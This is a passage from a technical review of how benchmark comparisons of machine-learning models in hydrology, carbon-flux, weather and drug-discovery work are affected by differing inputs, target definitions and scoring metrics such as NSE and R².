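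If a modeler assumes the days line up and averages the early Daymet and Maurer records from the example, the storm becomes 8.5 mm on Monday and 15.5 mm on Tuesday, and a sharp flood turns into a gentler one. If the modeler instead sets up a model with one product and runs it with the other, the simulated flood may arrive on the wrong day. Asadzadeh, Leon and Yang (2014) describe this kind of offset in daily river models, whose simulated response to a storm can come a day before the observed one.

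The penalty can be severe. Let *r* be the correlation between the flow on one day and the next, and suppose a simulation is perfect except that it runs a day early. Its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − *r*), so

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - 2(1 - r) = 2r - 1$$

The score is 0.8 on a slow river with *r* = 0.9. It is only 0.2 on a river that rises and falls quickly, with *r* = 0.6, even though every flood has exactly the right size and shape.

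The LSTM could work around the shift because it receives a year of daily values from each product and can learn a separate delay for each. Kratzert and colleagues traced how much each day's rainfall contributed to the predicted flow and found that Maurer's same-day rainfall contributed little. A traditional model with fixed equations can't correct the dates this way.

Even a network may have trouble if the date shift changes over time. Thornton and colleagues found that about 56% of US daily precipitation records came from readings before noon in 1988–1990, compared with about 84% in 2015–2017. In a product that doesn't correct the dates, recent rain is therefore more likely to be dated too late, and a temporal split would put more of the misdated rain in the later period.

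Correcting the dates can make the rainfall amounts less accurate. *An Extreme-Preserving Long-Term Gridded Daily Precipitation Data Set* compared two widely used gridded products with the underlying gauges and found that the largest one-day rainfall of the year was 27% too low in the products, mainly because of the time adjustment. A researcher who studies floods might reasonably prefer accurate amounts to accurate dates. Anyone trying to repeat a study needs to know a weather product's version as well as its name, since an update can move the rain by a day.

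### Newer products, and swapping one input at a time

Researchers can now use weather products other than the three in CAMELS. Agonafer, Wood and Wei (2026) presented *Benchmarking Meteorological Forcing Datasets for Hydrologic Applications* at a conference of CIROH, a US hydrology research institute. They trained identical LSTMs on five newer or rival products (PRISM, GridMET, nClimGrid, NLDAS-3 and GPEP) and tested them on all 671 CAMELS basins. The median NSE was 0.78 with PRISM, 0.74 with GridMET and 0.70 with nClimGrid.

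The team also divided the basins into four groups by elevation and four by aridity. Results with PRISM and GridMET were about equally good at all elevations, while results with the other three products improved with elevation. Every product did worse in arid basins, and the gaps between products were widest in basins that were both low and arid. The choice of weather product would therefore matter more in a sample with many such basins.

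The ranking of weather products also depends on the variable being predicted. When the same group used LSTMs to predict the water stored in snow at 800 stations in the western US, nClimGrid and PRISM did better than most of the other products.

These experiments changed so many variables at once that they don't show which matters most. Clerc-Schwarzenbach, Selleri and colleagues (2024), in *Large-sample hydrology*, swapped the variables one by one. They used HBV, a traditional model that treats a basin as a set of connected water stores, on 1,252 catchments in the US, Brazil and Great Britain. The original weather data came from each country's CAMELS dataset. The replacements came from Caravan, a popular collection that puts such datasets into a common format but substitutes a global product, ERA5-Land, for their weather data.

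The model's score fell in 1,134 catchments when the team replaced all the weather data, and in 1,169 when they replaced only the precipitation. The score was the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability and also has a maximum of 1. The replacement data for potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited, seemed much worse, with a median in the US more than five times that of the original data, but using them did less damage. HBV can partly compensate for such a bias during calibration. The team calibrated and scored the model on the same years, so the results show how well HBV can be fitted with each set of inputs, not how well it would predict new years.

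Caravan can also change inputs that look independent of the weather. Potential evaporation exceeded precipitation in 167 of the catchments according to the original data, but in 1,059 according to Caravan. A model that takes aridity as a catchment property would receive a very different description of the same catchment. Two studies can both be accurately described as using the American CAMELS basins even when one took its data from CAMELS and the other from Caravan.

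### A smaller gain from a new architecture

Reported gains from new architectures can be much smaller than these differences. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced h-Diffusion in *Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation*. The model refines random noise step by step into a series of hourly flows. They compared it with two LSTMs for hourly prediction, MTS-LSTM and MF-LSTM, on 516 basins.

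| Inputs | Test period | h-Diffusion | MTS-LSTM | MF-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "single forcing" | October 2008 – September 2014 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| three products | October 2003 – September 2008 | 0.804 | 0.812 | 0.805 |

The lead of 0.011 over MTS-LSTM is about a quarter of the gap between PRISM and GridMET in the CIROH comparison, and it becomes a deficit of 0.008 when all the models receive three weather products. A paper that reported only one of the two rows would have a new best model only if it chose the first.

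Even in the first row, the models don't have quite the same inputs. The two LSTMs use only NLDAS, while h-Diffusion also takes in daily flow simulated by another model that runs on Daymet, so it indirectly uses a second weather product. In the 2021 experiment, adding Daymet to NLDAS raised an LSTM's daily score by 0.07, so even a small part of that benefit could account for h-Diffusion's lead of 0.011. Yang and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from the daily simulation, which fits this explanation, but they don't separate the effect of the simulation from that of the weather data behind it. Giving the LSTMs both products in the same test years would show whether the extra weather data explains the lead.

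All three models scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher in the second row, but this doesn't show how much the additional weather data helped, because the choice of data also changed the test years. Maurer data in CAMELS end in December 2008, so the runs with three products had to stop by then. The single-forcing runs covered the six years from October 2008, and the two test periods do not overlap. Some of the increase is probably due to the additional weather data, but the test years in the second row may also have been easier.

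The team could have avoided this problem by also scoring the single-forcing models on 2003–2008, which NLDAS and Daymet cover as well. Kratzert and colleagues tested all seven input sets on 1989–1999, which all three products cover, but their results therefore don't measure performance in recent decades. Any benchmark that requires Maurer has a similar limitation.

Inputs can restrict a study in other ways. Of the three products, only NLDAS had hourly values, so Yang and colleagues repeated each daily value from the other two 24 times. They also point out that all three records were compiled after the weather had occurred, so nobody yet knows whether combining products helps as much when a forecaster has to use predicted weather.

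### Yesterday's flow as an input

The most powerful input is a recent measurement of the target itself. *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations* (Nearing, Klotz and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between simulation models, which calculate flow from the weather and basin properties, and autoregressive models, which also receive past flow measurements. In its experiment on the 531 basins, giving an LSTM the previous day's flow raised the median NSE from 0.796 to 0.879.

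Giving a model recent flow measurements makes the task easier, because rivers change slowly. On a river where the correlation between one day's flow and the next is *r* = 0.9, the neighbour-copying model from the discussion of random splits could use yesterday's flow as its neighbour and, without any weather data, score about as well as an LSTM with three weather products. A simulation model must estimate how much water the basin holds from months of rain, snow and temperature data, and an error in the rainfall can affect its predictions for weeks. A recent flow measurement corrects much of that error. It can also reveal a storm that the rain gauges missed, but only after the river has started to rise, so the predicted peak comes late.

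The advantage depends on how recent the measurement is. Nearing and colleagues found that the autoregressive models were hardly better than the simulation model when the delay was more than about five days. A paper that uses past flow as an input should therefore say so and report the delay.

*Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (Jamaat, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results that allow the effect of an extra input to be compared with that of a change of model. All the models used Daymet and the same 531 basins. A plain LSTM scored 0.74, and a hybrid of HBV and a neural network scored 0.75. An LSTM that also received yesterday's flow scored 0.84, even though it used three weather variables and the plain LSTM used five. That gain over the plain LSTM was ten times the hybrid's. Likewise, when Yang and colleagues gave h-Diffusion five hours of recent flow, its score in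 the single-forcing test rose from 0.774 to 0.827, an increase nearly five times its lead over MTS-LSTM.

How much past flow improves a model depends on its other inputs. In *Enhancing streamflow forecast and extracting insights using long-short term memory networks* (2019), Feng, Fang and Shen also gave past flow to an LSTM, but with only one weather product. Nearing and colleagues report that this raised the score from 0.714 to 0.852, a gain of 0.138, compared with 0.083 in their own experiment. They attribute their smaller gain to a better starting point, since their LSTM already had three weather products. Better rainfall data and recent flow provide some of the same information, so a model that has one gains less from the other.

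Autoregressive models, which use past flow measurements as input, are appropriate for flood forecasting on a river with a working gauge. But their results don't apply to a river without a gauge, or to a study of how flow will change over the next fifty years. Some studies fall between these cases. *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2026) predicts flow at an upstream site and lists flow at a downstream gauge among its inputs. This is sensible where such a gauge exists, but it isn't the same task as predicting flow on a river with no gauges.

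### Is the use of more inputs a merit of the model?

Developers of a new model could object that requiring equal inputs is unfair. If their model can use three weather products and a competing model can use only one, that ability is a reason to prefer their model, and a benchmark limited to one product will not measure it. Nearing and colleagues recommend giving models all available data whenever possible, which is good advice for someone who wants the best prediction.

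The 2021 experiment allows a partial test of the objection, because Kratzert and colleagues also ran a traditional model, the Sacramento Soil Moisture Accounting model (SAC-SMA). Earlier benchmark models had all used Maurer alone, so the team recalibrated SAC-SMA with each product, ten times per basin. Because SAC-SMA accepts only one rainfall record at a time, the team used all three by averaging the flows from the separate runs.

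| | Weakest single product | All three products | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-SMA | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.068 |
| LSTM | 0.747 | 0.821 | 0.074 |
| LSTM's lead | 0.110 | 0.116 | |

If the LSTM used three weather products and SAC-SMA used only one, the LSTM would lead by 0.184, but more than a third of that lead would come from the weather data. When both models have access to the same products, the LSTM leads by 0.11 or 0.12. SAC-SMA gained nearly as much from the extra products as the LSTM did, although it could use them only as a simple average.

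The objection still has some force, because the LSTM does seem to make better use of the same data. It started closer to a perfect score of 1, where further gains are harder, yet three products removed 29% of its remaining shortfall, compared with 19% for SAC-SMA. The third product also helped the LSTM noticeably but added little to SAC-SMA. Demonstrating this merit requires offering the data to both models. If only the new model receives the extra data, the comparison can't establish whether it uses data well or merely has more.

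### Fixed inputs, open inputs and ablation

A benchmark can serve both purposes by having two tracks. In a fixed-input track, every model receives the same variables from the same version of the same product, so differences in scores can't come from the input data. In an open track, entrants choose their own inputs, and the ranking shows which complete system predicts best. In either track, models that receive past values of the target need a separate ranking, with a stated delay before those values become available.

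Some researchers already informally keep to a fixed set of inputs, but not all do. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) uses five Daymet variables and 27 catchment properties to match an earlier study. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), also an architecture paper, lists variables from all three CAMELS weather products.

The weather product chosen for the fixed track may favor one kind of model. For example, a shift in the rainfall dates penalizes a model that can't adjust for it. The product also becomes outdated, and a track built on Maurer could never include a test year after 2008. Using two or three products in turn would reduce the first problem, and regular updates would deal with the second, although the old models would then have to be run again. In the open track, a group may win because it has better data. If every open entry also had to enter the fixed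 track, readers could see how much of its score depended on the additional inputs.

The alternative is an ablation, in which researchers remove one input at a time, retrain the model and record how far the score falls. This requires no agreement between groups and shows which inputs a model depends on, but it can mislead when inputs overlap. In the table of seven input sets, removing Maurer from the full set lowers the score by only 0.01, while removing NLDAS lowers it by 0.03. The small drop understates how useful Maurer is, since Maurer alone scores slightly higher than NLDAS alone. Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but while the three products require only seven cases, the 15 individual variables they contain would require 32,767.

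The choice of summary statistic can also change which inputs appear better. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) tested LSTMs in southern Africa with different inputs. Adding weather variables from ERA5-Land to a rainfall product lowered the median NSE from −0.378 to −0.694, but raised the mean from −4.688 to −4.115 and reduced the number of stations with a negative score from 41 to 36. An input set from Caravan did better on all three measures, with a median of 0.109. That set dropped the original rainfall product and also added catchment properties, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone.

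An ablation of one model also reveals little about other models. If removing an input worsens a new model's score by 0.05, an older model might have gained just as much from receiving that input. A fixed-input track is therefore better for comparing models, and an ablation is a useful supplement if researchers run it on every model. Nested input sets, which CarbonFluxBench uses for carbon fluxes, are a compromise that requires less computation. Each set contains the previous one, so researchers can test every model on the same few sets, but the benefit attributed to an input still depends on when it is added.

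## Different definitions of the quantity being predicted

Two groups can use the same sites, split and inputs and still train their models to predict different quantities. This is easy to overlook when the quantities have the same name. GPP at a flux tower, for example, is calculated in many steps rather than measured directly, and changing one step changes the values the model is trained to predict.

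### From raw tower data to a target

*The FLUXNET2015 dataset and the ONEFlux processing pipeline for eddy covariance data* (Pastorello, Trotta and colleagues, 2020) describes this calculation for records from 212 flux towers. The ONEFlux software starts with the average flux that each tower's team has computed for every half-hour or hour. To get NEE, it adds the change in the carbon dioxide stored in the air below the sensors, which the flux does not include. Some towers have a column of sensors to measure this storage. For tall towers without one, the software estimates the change from the single sensor at the top, and for low towers over short vegetation it assumes the change is zero.

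Next, the software removes calm periods, many of them at night. Plants and soil keep releasing carbon dioxide when the air is still, but the gas can drift away sideways without passing the sensors, so the tower records too little respiration. Calm air is usually identified by low friction velocity, a measure of turbulence that the dataset labels USTAR. At night NEE consists only of respiration, which depends on temperature but shouldn't depend on turbulence. If the measured flux rises with friction velocity at a given temperature, the tower must be missing some of the gas. ONEFlux sets a threshold at the friction velocity where the flux stops rising and discards NEE values measured below it.

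The threshold is uncertain because the data are noisy. ONEFlux estimates it with two methods, repeats each on 100 random resamples of a year's data, and picks 40 values that represent the spread of the results. It then processes the record once with each value. Users must also choose whether to let the threshold change from year to year. A changing threshold can create false differences between years, while a constant one doesn't account for tree growth or new equipment.

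The filter adds to the gaps left by broken instruments and power cuts. ONEFlux fills these gaps with the average flux at nearby times when sunlight, temperature and humidity were similar. Upscaling models often use the same weather variables as inputs, so the filled values are probably easier to predict than measurements. A study that keeps the filled values may report a higher score than one that drops them.

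The last major step splits NEE into GPP and RECO. The night-time method fits a curve of respiration against temperature to night-time data, in windows of about two weeks, and uses the curve to estimate daytime respiration. GPP is then RECO − NEE. The day-time method fits a single model of photosynthesis and respiration, in which photosynthesis depends on light and the dryness of the air. Some forest towers have a third estimate of RECO, based only on measurements from just after sunset. *Partitioning net carbon dioxide fluxes into photosynthesis and respiration using neural networks* adds another method and tests it on 36 of the towers.

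GPP and RECO are therefore model estimates. A machine-learning model that receives air temperature can score well on RECO by learning the curve used to produce the RECO values, even if that curve does not describe the real forest. Pastorello and colleagues advise users to work with both the night-time and day-time versions and treat the difference between them as uncertainty.

With 40 thresholds, two ways of pooling them across years and two main partitioning methods, ONEFlux computes 160 versions of GPP for a tower with a long record. The variable names identify the version. GPP_NT_VUT_USTAR50, for example, has four parts:

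| Part | Meaning | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPP | carbon taken up by photosynthesis | RECO, NEE |
| NT | night-time partitioning | DT, day-time partitioning |
| VUT | the threshold can vary from year to year | CUT, one constant threshold |
| USTAR50 | NEE filtered with the median threshold | MEAN, the average of the 40 versions; REF, the version most similar to the other 39 |

The simplified FLUXNET2015 download for less experienced users contains GPP_NT_VUT_REF but not GPP_NT_VUT_USTAR50. Two groups could both report using night-time gross primary production (GPP) from FLUXNET2015 and have different values. For this reason, Pastorello and colleagues ask users to state which version they used.

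The variable name also leaves out the time step, which appears only in the file name. ONEFlux selects the REF version separately for each time step, so averaging the half-hourly REF values over a day may not give the daily REF value.

The time step can change a score even when the data are identical. Suppose that half-hourly NEE at a tower has a variance of 40, of which 30 comes from the cycle of day and night and 10 from differences between days. A model that predicts only the daily cycle, but does so perfectly, has an NSE of 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. Daily averages remove the cycle, so the same model scores 0 on them. Averaging also tends to raise scores, because random measurement errors partly cancel over the 48 half-hours of a day. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the tower.

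### Why NEE scores are lower than GPP scores

NEE is a small difference between two larger quantities, which makes it harder to predict in relative terms. Suppose a model predicts GPP and RECO with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. When the researcher subtracts one prediction from the other to get NEE, the errors don't cancel and their variances add up to 2. The target's variance, however, is usually smaller for NEE, because GPP and RECO tend to rise and fall together. With variances of 16 for GPP, 9 for RECO and 4 for NEE, the scores are:

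| Target | Error variance | Target variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPP | 1 | 16 | 1 − 1/16 = 0.94 |
| RECO | 1 | 9 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 |
| NEE | 2 | 4 | 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 |

These variances imply a correlation of 0.875 between GPP and RECO, which is plausible for an ecosystem where both peak in summer. All three scores describe the same model. If another group published an R² of 0.60 for NEE at the same tower, the score would look much worse than 0.94 for GPP, but the other group's model would predict NEE better, with an error variance of 1.6 instead of 2.

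The result depends on how the errors are related. If the model tends to overestimate GPP and RECO at the same time, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the error variance of NEE is 1 and R² rises to 0.75. With a correlation of −0.5, R² falls to 0.25. Published GPP and RECO scores are therefore not enough to work out a model's NEE score.

If the night-time method overestimates respiration, it overestimates GPP by the same amount, so these errors in the targets cancel in NEE. NEE is the closest of the three to what the tower measured, although it has the lowest score in the example.

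### Three versions of yesterday's weather

Weather forecasters face a similar problem, because nobody has measured the atmosphere everywhere. Forecasting centres estimate its state by combining observations with a short model forecast, and call the result an analysis. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to past decades. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, while ECMWF's physics-based forecasting system, the IFS, starts from the centre's newer and more detailed operational analysis. Researchers can check a forecast against ERA5, the operational analysis, or weather station measurements.

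*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) compares most AI models with ERA5 but the IFS with its own analysis. If it used ERA5 for both, the IFS would have an error before its forecast began, because the two analyses differ. The drawback is that two forecasts on the same scorecard may have different targets. To allow a like-for-like comparison, the benchmark also includes an older version of the IFS that starts from ERA5. For rainfall, it compares all models with ERA5, but Rasp and colleagues call this a placeholder because ERA5 often disagrees with rain gauges.

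Scoring each forecast against its own system's analysis can favour the system with the blurrier analysis. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *HealDA* with a neural network that produces an analysis directly from observations. They scored several sets of forecasts against both ERA5 and the network's analysis. When they switched from ERA5 to the network's analysis, every system's forecasts of humidity about 3 km above the ground seemed to improve as much as if they had been made 12 to 24 hours later, although the forecasts were unchanged. The network's humidity fields were smoother than ERA5's, so they contained less of the small-scale detail that forecasts get wrong. The effect was absent for large-scale pressure patterns, which have little such detail. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a 24-hour gain corresponds to about a decade of traditional model development.

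The choice of reference can also change which model scores better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022. The operational analysis contained 795,818 records, counting each grid cell and time separately, and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. For the predicted probability of a record three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS ensemble against the operational analysis, but worse against ERA5. Most of the drop came from records found only in the operational analysis. WeatherNext 2, which had been trained on that analysis, gave them high probabilities, so they counted as hits against the operational analysis and false alarms against ERA5.

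*Beyond the record* (2026) found the reverse for models trained on ERA5. Three of them predicted temperature better than the IFS ensemble when the reference was ERA5, but against the operational analysis, their errors two days ahead were 43% to 61% larger than the ensemble's. These figures cover ordinary weather as well as records, so the problem isn't confined to extremes, although Wessel and colleagues found it much worse for extremes in their own comparison. Physics-based models also score better against their own analyses. In *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), the overall score of the American GFS model rose from 26.8 to 30.3 when its own analysis replaced ERA5, and its score for tropical cyclones rose from 41.7 to 50.2.

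Weather station observations could settle such disputes, since no model in the heat study had trained directly on them. Measured against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 again predicted records better than the IFS ensemble, by 10% three days ahead. This supports the result from the operational analysis, though the stations are not fully independent because both analyses had already included their observations. Wessel and colleagues also corrected the scores by treating the disagreement between the two analyses as random misclassification. After this correction, the AI models were ahead with either analysis.

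Weather stations are unevenly spread and vary in quality, and a thermometer in a valley may not represent the average over a grid cell 25 km wide. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven AI models over India and found errors 15% to 45% larger against 458 stations than against ERA5. Some of the increase probably reflects weaknesses in ERA5 that the models trained on it share, but some may come from comparing a point with an area. Suppose a forecast of the grid-cell average has an RMSE of 1 °C, and the station differs from that average by a root-mean-square 0.8 °C, independently of the forecast error. The RMSE at the station is then √(1 + 0.64) = 1.28 °C, which is 28% larger even though the forecast is no worse.

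### Pooling measurements from different laboratories

In drug discovery, the target may combine measurements that aren't equivalent. Chemists often describe how strongly a compound blocks a protein by its IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity in a given test. This value depends on the test. In the simplest case, the compound competes with the enzyme's normal substrate for the same spot, and

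$$\text{IC}_{50} = K_i\left(1 + \frac{[S]}{K_m}\right)$$

where $[S]$ is the concentration of the substrate, $K_m$ describes how readily the enzyme processes it, and $K_i$ measures how tightly the compound binds. A laboratory that sets $[S]$ equal to $K_m$ gets an IC50 of twice $K_i$, while one that uses nine times as much substrate gets ten times $K_i$. Both are correct, but they differ by a factor of five for the same compound and protein. $K_i$ doesn't depend on the substrate, so it should in principle be easier to compare.

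Researchers pool IC50 values from different tests because most tests cover few compounds. ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements, contains more than 85,000 IC50 tests, but only 54 of them cover more than 500 compounds. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, estimated the error that pooling introduces by comparing cases where two tests had measured the same compound against the same protein. They used logarithmic units, where a difference of 0.3 is a factor of two and 1 is a factor of ten.

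| Measurement | Selection of tests | Differ by more than 0.3 | Differ by more than 1 | R² between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC50 | minimal | 64% | 27% | 0.31 |
| IC50 | strict | 48% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Ki | minimal | 67% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Ki | strict | 69% | 32% | −0.33 |
| Ki | strict, suspect tests removed | 58% | 25% | 0.65 |

For the strict selection, Landrum and Riniker combined tests only if nearly all their recorded conditions matched. This improved agreement between IC50 values but discarded almost 99% of the data. To their surprise, Ki values agreed no better than IC50 values, and the strict selection made Ki agreement worse. They traced much of the problem to a group of related papers with inconsistent results for one enzyme, and agreement improved once they removed 239 tests that overlapped with this group. They found the cause only by reading the original papers, so an automatic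 filter would probably have missed it.

Converting the values to labels such as "active" and "inactive" doesn't remove the disagreement. With a cutoff of one micromole per litre, the correlation between the labels from two IC50 tests was only 0.57 with the minimal selection, but 0.87 with the strict selection.

Some studies also mix the two kinds of measurement. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* pools Ki and IC50 values for compounds that block a blood-clotting enzyme, and acknowledges that the result is neither quantity. It excludes 49 compounds whose two values differed by more than a factor of ten. This precaution is sensible, but it works only for compounds with both kinds of measurement, so a compound with a single, equally misleading value stays in the dataset.

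### The noise ceiling

A noisy target limits how high even a perfect model can score. Suppose each measurement is the true value plus an independent random error, and let *T* be the variance of the true values and *E* the variance of the errors. A model that predicts every true value exactly still has a mean squared error of *E* when a researcher compares it with the measurements, so its score is

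$$\text{NSE}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{E}{T+E} = \frac{T}{T+E}$$

Repeated measurements make it possible to estimate this ceiling. If a researcher uses one laboratory's values to predict another's, both errors count, and the mean squared error is 2*E*. The agreement between the laboratories is then

$$R^2_{\text{rep}} = 1 - \frac{2E}{T+E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{NSE}_{\max} = \frac{1 + R^2_{\text{rep}}}{2}$$

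For the IC50 values that Landrum and Riniker compared, this gives a ceiling of about 0.66 with the minimal selection and 0.82 with the strict one. These estimates are rough because they rely on the assumptions that the laboratories are equally accurate and that compounds with repeated tests are typical, and the strict estimate is based on only 340 compounds. Still, a model that scores 0.60 on the minimal selection may be closer to its ceiling than one that scores 0.70 on the strict selection.

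The ceiling comes from noise in the test data. Landrum and Riniker say that noise in the training data also limits accuracy, and in practice it usually does. But a model with enough training data can average out random errors and become more accurate than the individual measurements it learned from. The test score will not show this improvement, because the test measurements are just as noisy.

Noise also makes real improvements look smaller. With a ceiling of 0.66, a model that explains an additional 10% of the variance in the true values gains only 0.066 in the reported score. The ranking stays the same on average if all models are scored against the same noisy target, but detecting the difference takes more test data.

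A score close to the ceiling should prompt a check for errors. A model given only a compound's structure would have to predict the true values almost perfectly to score 0.65 on the minimally selected IC50 data. A model with that score is more likely to be predicting some of the measurement error. As with the repeated fish tests, a random split can put compounds from one paper in both the training and test sets, and the model can then learn that laboratory's bias. Its score could even exceed the ceiling. A high score could also be legitimate if most of the test values came from one consistent laboratory, because the ceiling for that test set would be higher. Keeping all compounds from a paper on the same side of the split would help to distinguish these explanations.

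In weather forecasting, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues found that ERA5 and the operational analysis typically differ by about 25 m²/s² in a standard measure of upper-air pressure, or 2.5 m in the height of a pressure surface. They suspect that ERA5's true error is larger, because the two analyses share data and software. An AI forecast that starts from ERA5 initially has no error against ERA5. As long as its error stays below 2.5 m, it probably matches ERA5 more closely than ERA5 matches the atmosphere, so small differences between models in this range mean little.

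In flux data, the highest score a model can reach depends on how the target was calculated. Gap-filled values and respiration estimates are calculated with formulas, so they contain less random noise than direct measurements. A near-perfect score on them may mean only that the model has learned the formula.

### When different targets are legitimate

Users need different quantities, so researchers shouldn't all adopt one target. Measuring how much carbon a forest removes from the air requires net ecosystem exchange (NEE), while studying plant growth requires gross primary production (GPP). A farmer wants the temperature at the farm, but a river-flow model requires rainfall over the whole basin. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) points out that industry and the public mostly use forecasts for specific places, which is a good reason to test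 against weather stations. Soil moisture can also be defined at a point or over an area. Sungmin O (2026), in *Machine Learning for Land Modeling*, presents SoMoBench, a benchmark that uses scattered sensor readings to provide daily values for whole grid cells.

Forecasts of the same variable can legitimately describe different things. Wessel and colleagues explain that an AI model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, whereas the IFS's single high-resolution run is one outcome that could physically happen. The average rarely reaches a record because it blends hotter and cooler possibilities, so a comparison restricted to days when a record occurred favours the single run. This doesn't show that the run is the better forecast. It provides a realistic weather map, but the average has a smaller typical error. To compare the underlying systems, Wessel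 and colleagues recommend testing the probabilities that each assigns to the possible outcomes.

One model can also serve several kinds of user. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) has separate outputs for the gridded analysis, weather stations and rainfall. Its station output had much smaller temperature errors at stations than ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS. This comparison is fair for a user who wants the best station forecast, but some of the advantage may come from training for that target rather than from a better model of the atmosphere. The paper also tests the gridded output against stations, where its wind-speed error was 5% smaller than those of the competing models. This result is more informative about the model because it doesn't rely on an output built for stations.

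Researchers can sometimes convert one model's predictions to another model's target without retraining either. For example, subtracting a model's GPP and RECO predictions gives a prediction of NEE, which can be compared with the output of a model trained on NEE. NEE predictions can't be converted back to GPP and RECO, because many combinations of the two give the same NEE. Similarly, an IC50 can be converted to a Ki only if the laboratory reported the substrate concentration and the way the compound acts is known. Where no conversion exists, one model must be retrained on the other's target before their scores can be compared.

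## How the choice of metric changes the result

To score a model, researchers reduce thousands of prediction errors to one number. They can choose among several formulas and apply them to the whole test set or to one site at a time. These choices can change the score, and sometimes the ranking of two models, even though the predictions stay the same.

### Two formulas called R²

Machine-learning papers usually compute R² with the NSE formula, but other authors use the name for the square of the correlation *r* between predictions and observations. Suppose the observations are 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The predictions rise in exact proportion to the observations, so *r* = 1 and the squared correlation is a perfect 1. The NSE formula gives

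$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1^2+2^2+3^2}{(1-2)^2+(2-2)^2+(3-2)^2} = 1 - \frac{14}{2} = -6$$

By one definition the model is flawless, and by the other it is far worse than predicting the mean every time.

The gap between the two follows from a decomposition of NSE that Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, works through. Let α be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the observations, and let *b* be the difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation of the observations. The decomposition can then take the form

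$$\text{NSE} = r^2 - (\alpha - r)^2 - b^2$$

Both subtracted terms are squares, so NSE cannot exceed the squared correlation. In the example, *r* is 1, α is 2 and *b*² is 6, which gives 1 − 1 − 6 = −6. Most of the reduction comes from the error in the predicted mean, which is twice the observed mean.

The squared correlation is the NSE a model would reach if its predictions were shifted and rescaled in the best possible way, which requires knowing the test observations. It can be a sensible measure when users will recalibrate the model at each site or only want to know which days are higher than others. But it doesn't measure how close the predictions are to the observations. Both formulas are probably called R² because they give the same value for a straight line fitted by least squares and scored on the data used to fit it. On test data they can differ by any amount, so Schür and colleagues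 have good reason to ask toxicity researchers to state which R² they use.

### Raw values or logarithms

Researchers can also transform the data before they compute the score. Toxicity studies normally work with logarithms, because lethal concentrations range over many powers of ten, while most river-flow studies score the flow itself. Here are two models that predict the same three observations:

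| | Observations | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 1, 10, 100 | 2, 20, 50 | 10, 10, 100 |
| NSE, raw values | | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| NSE, logarithms | | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Model C is off by a factor of two on every prediction. Model D gets two predictions right and is off by a factor of ten on the other, but that error is only nine units because it falls on the smallest value. Model D therefore has the lower error on raw values, while model C has the lower error on logarithms.

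Koutsoyiannis gives a less artificial case, a simulated series with frequent high peaks that the model fails to capture. The model scores very poorly on all the metrics when they are applied to the raw values, but much better after a logarithmic transformation. He argues that such a model isn't useless, although he accepts that users ultimately care about the original values. A good score on logarithms is little help in designing a flood wall, which has to withstand the actual peaks.

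### The whole can score higher than every part

*The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) can be higher for a whole river record than for any of its parts. In the opening example, a model scores 0.77 over one stretch of a record and 0.75 over the next, which contains a large flood, but 0.80 over the two combined.

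The cause is the denominator. NSE compares the errors in each part with the spread of the observations around that part's own mean. When a researcher joins the parts, the errors simply add up, but a single mean now has to serve for both, and it fits each part less well. With $n_k$ observations in part *k*, a mean of $\bar{y}_k$ in that part and an overall mean of $\bar{y}$,

$$\text{spread of the whole} = \sum_k (\text{spread within part } k) + \sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2$$

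The second sum grows with the distance between the parts' means, and the model gets credit for it.

A small case shows how large the effect can be:

| | Observations | Predictions | Squared error | Squared spread | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Second part | 11, 12, 13 | 11.5, 12, 12.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both together | all six | all six | 1 | 154 | 0.99 |

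Variation within the parts accounts for only 4 of the pooled spread of 154. The other 150 comes from the difference between their means, 2 and 12.

Klotz's supplement to the paper proves that the pooled score can't fall below that of the worst part. If the worst part scores 0.6, the squared error in every part is at most 40% of that part's spread, so the total error is at most 40% of the summed spreads. The pooled spread is at least as large as that sum, so the pooled score is at least 0.6. The pooled score can exceed that of the best part, and its only upper limit is 1. It can also be lower than the average of the parts' scores if the model does badly in the part with the largest spread.

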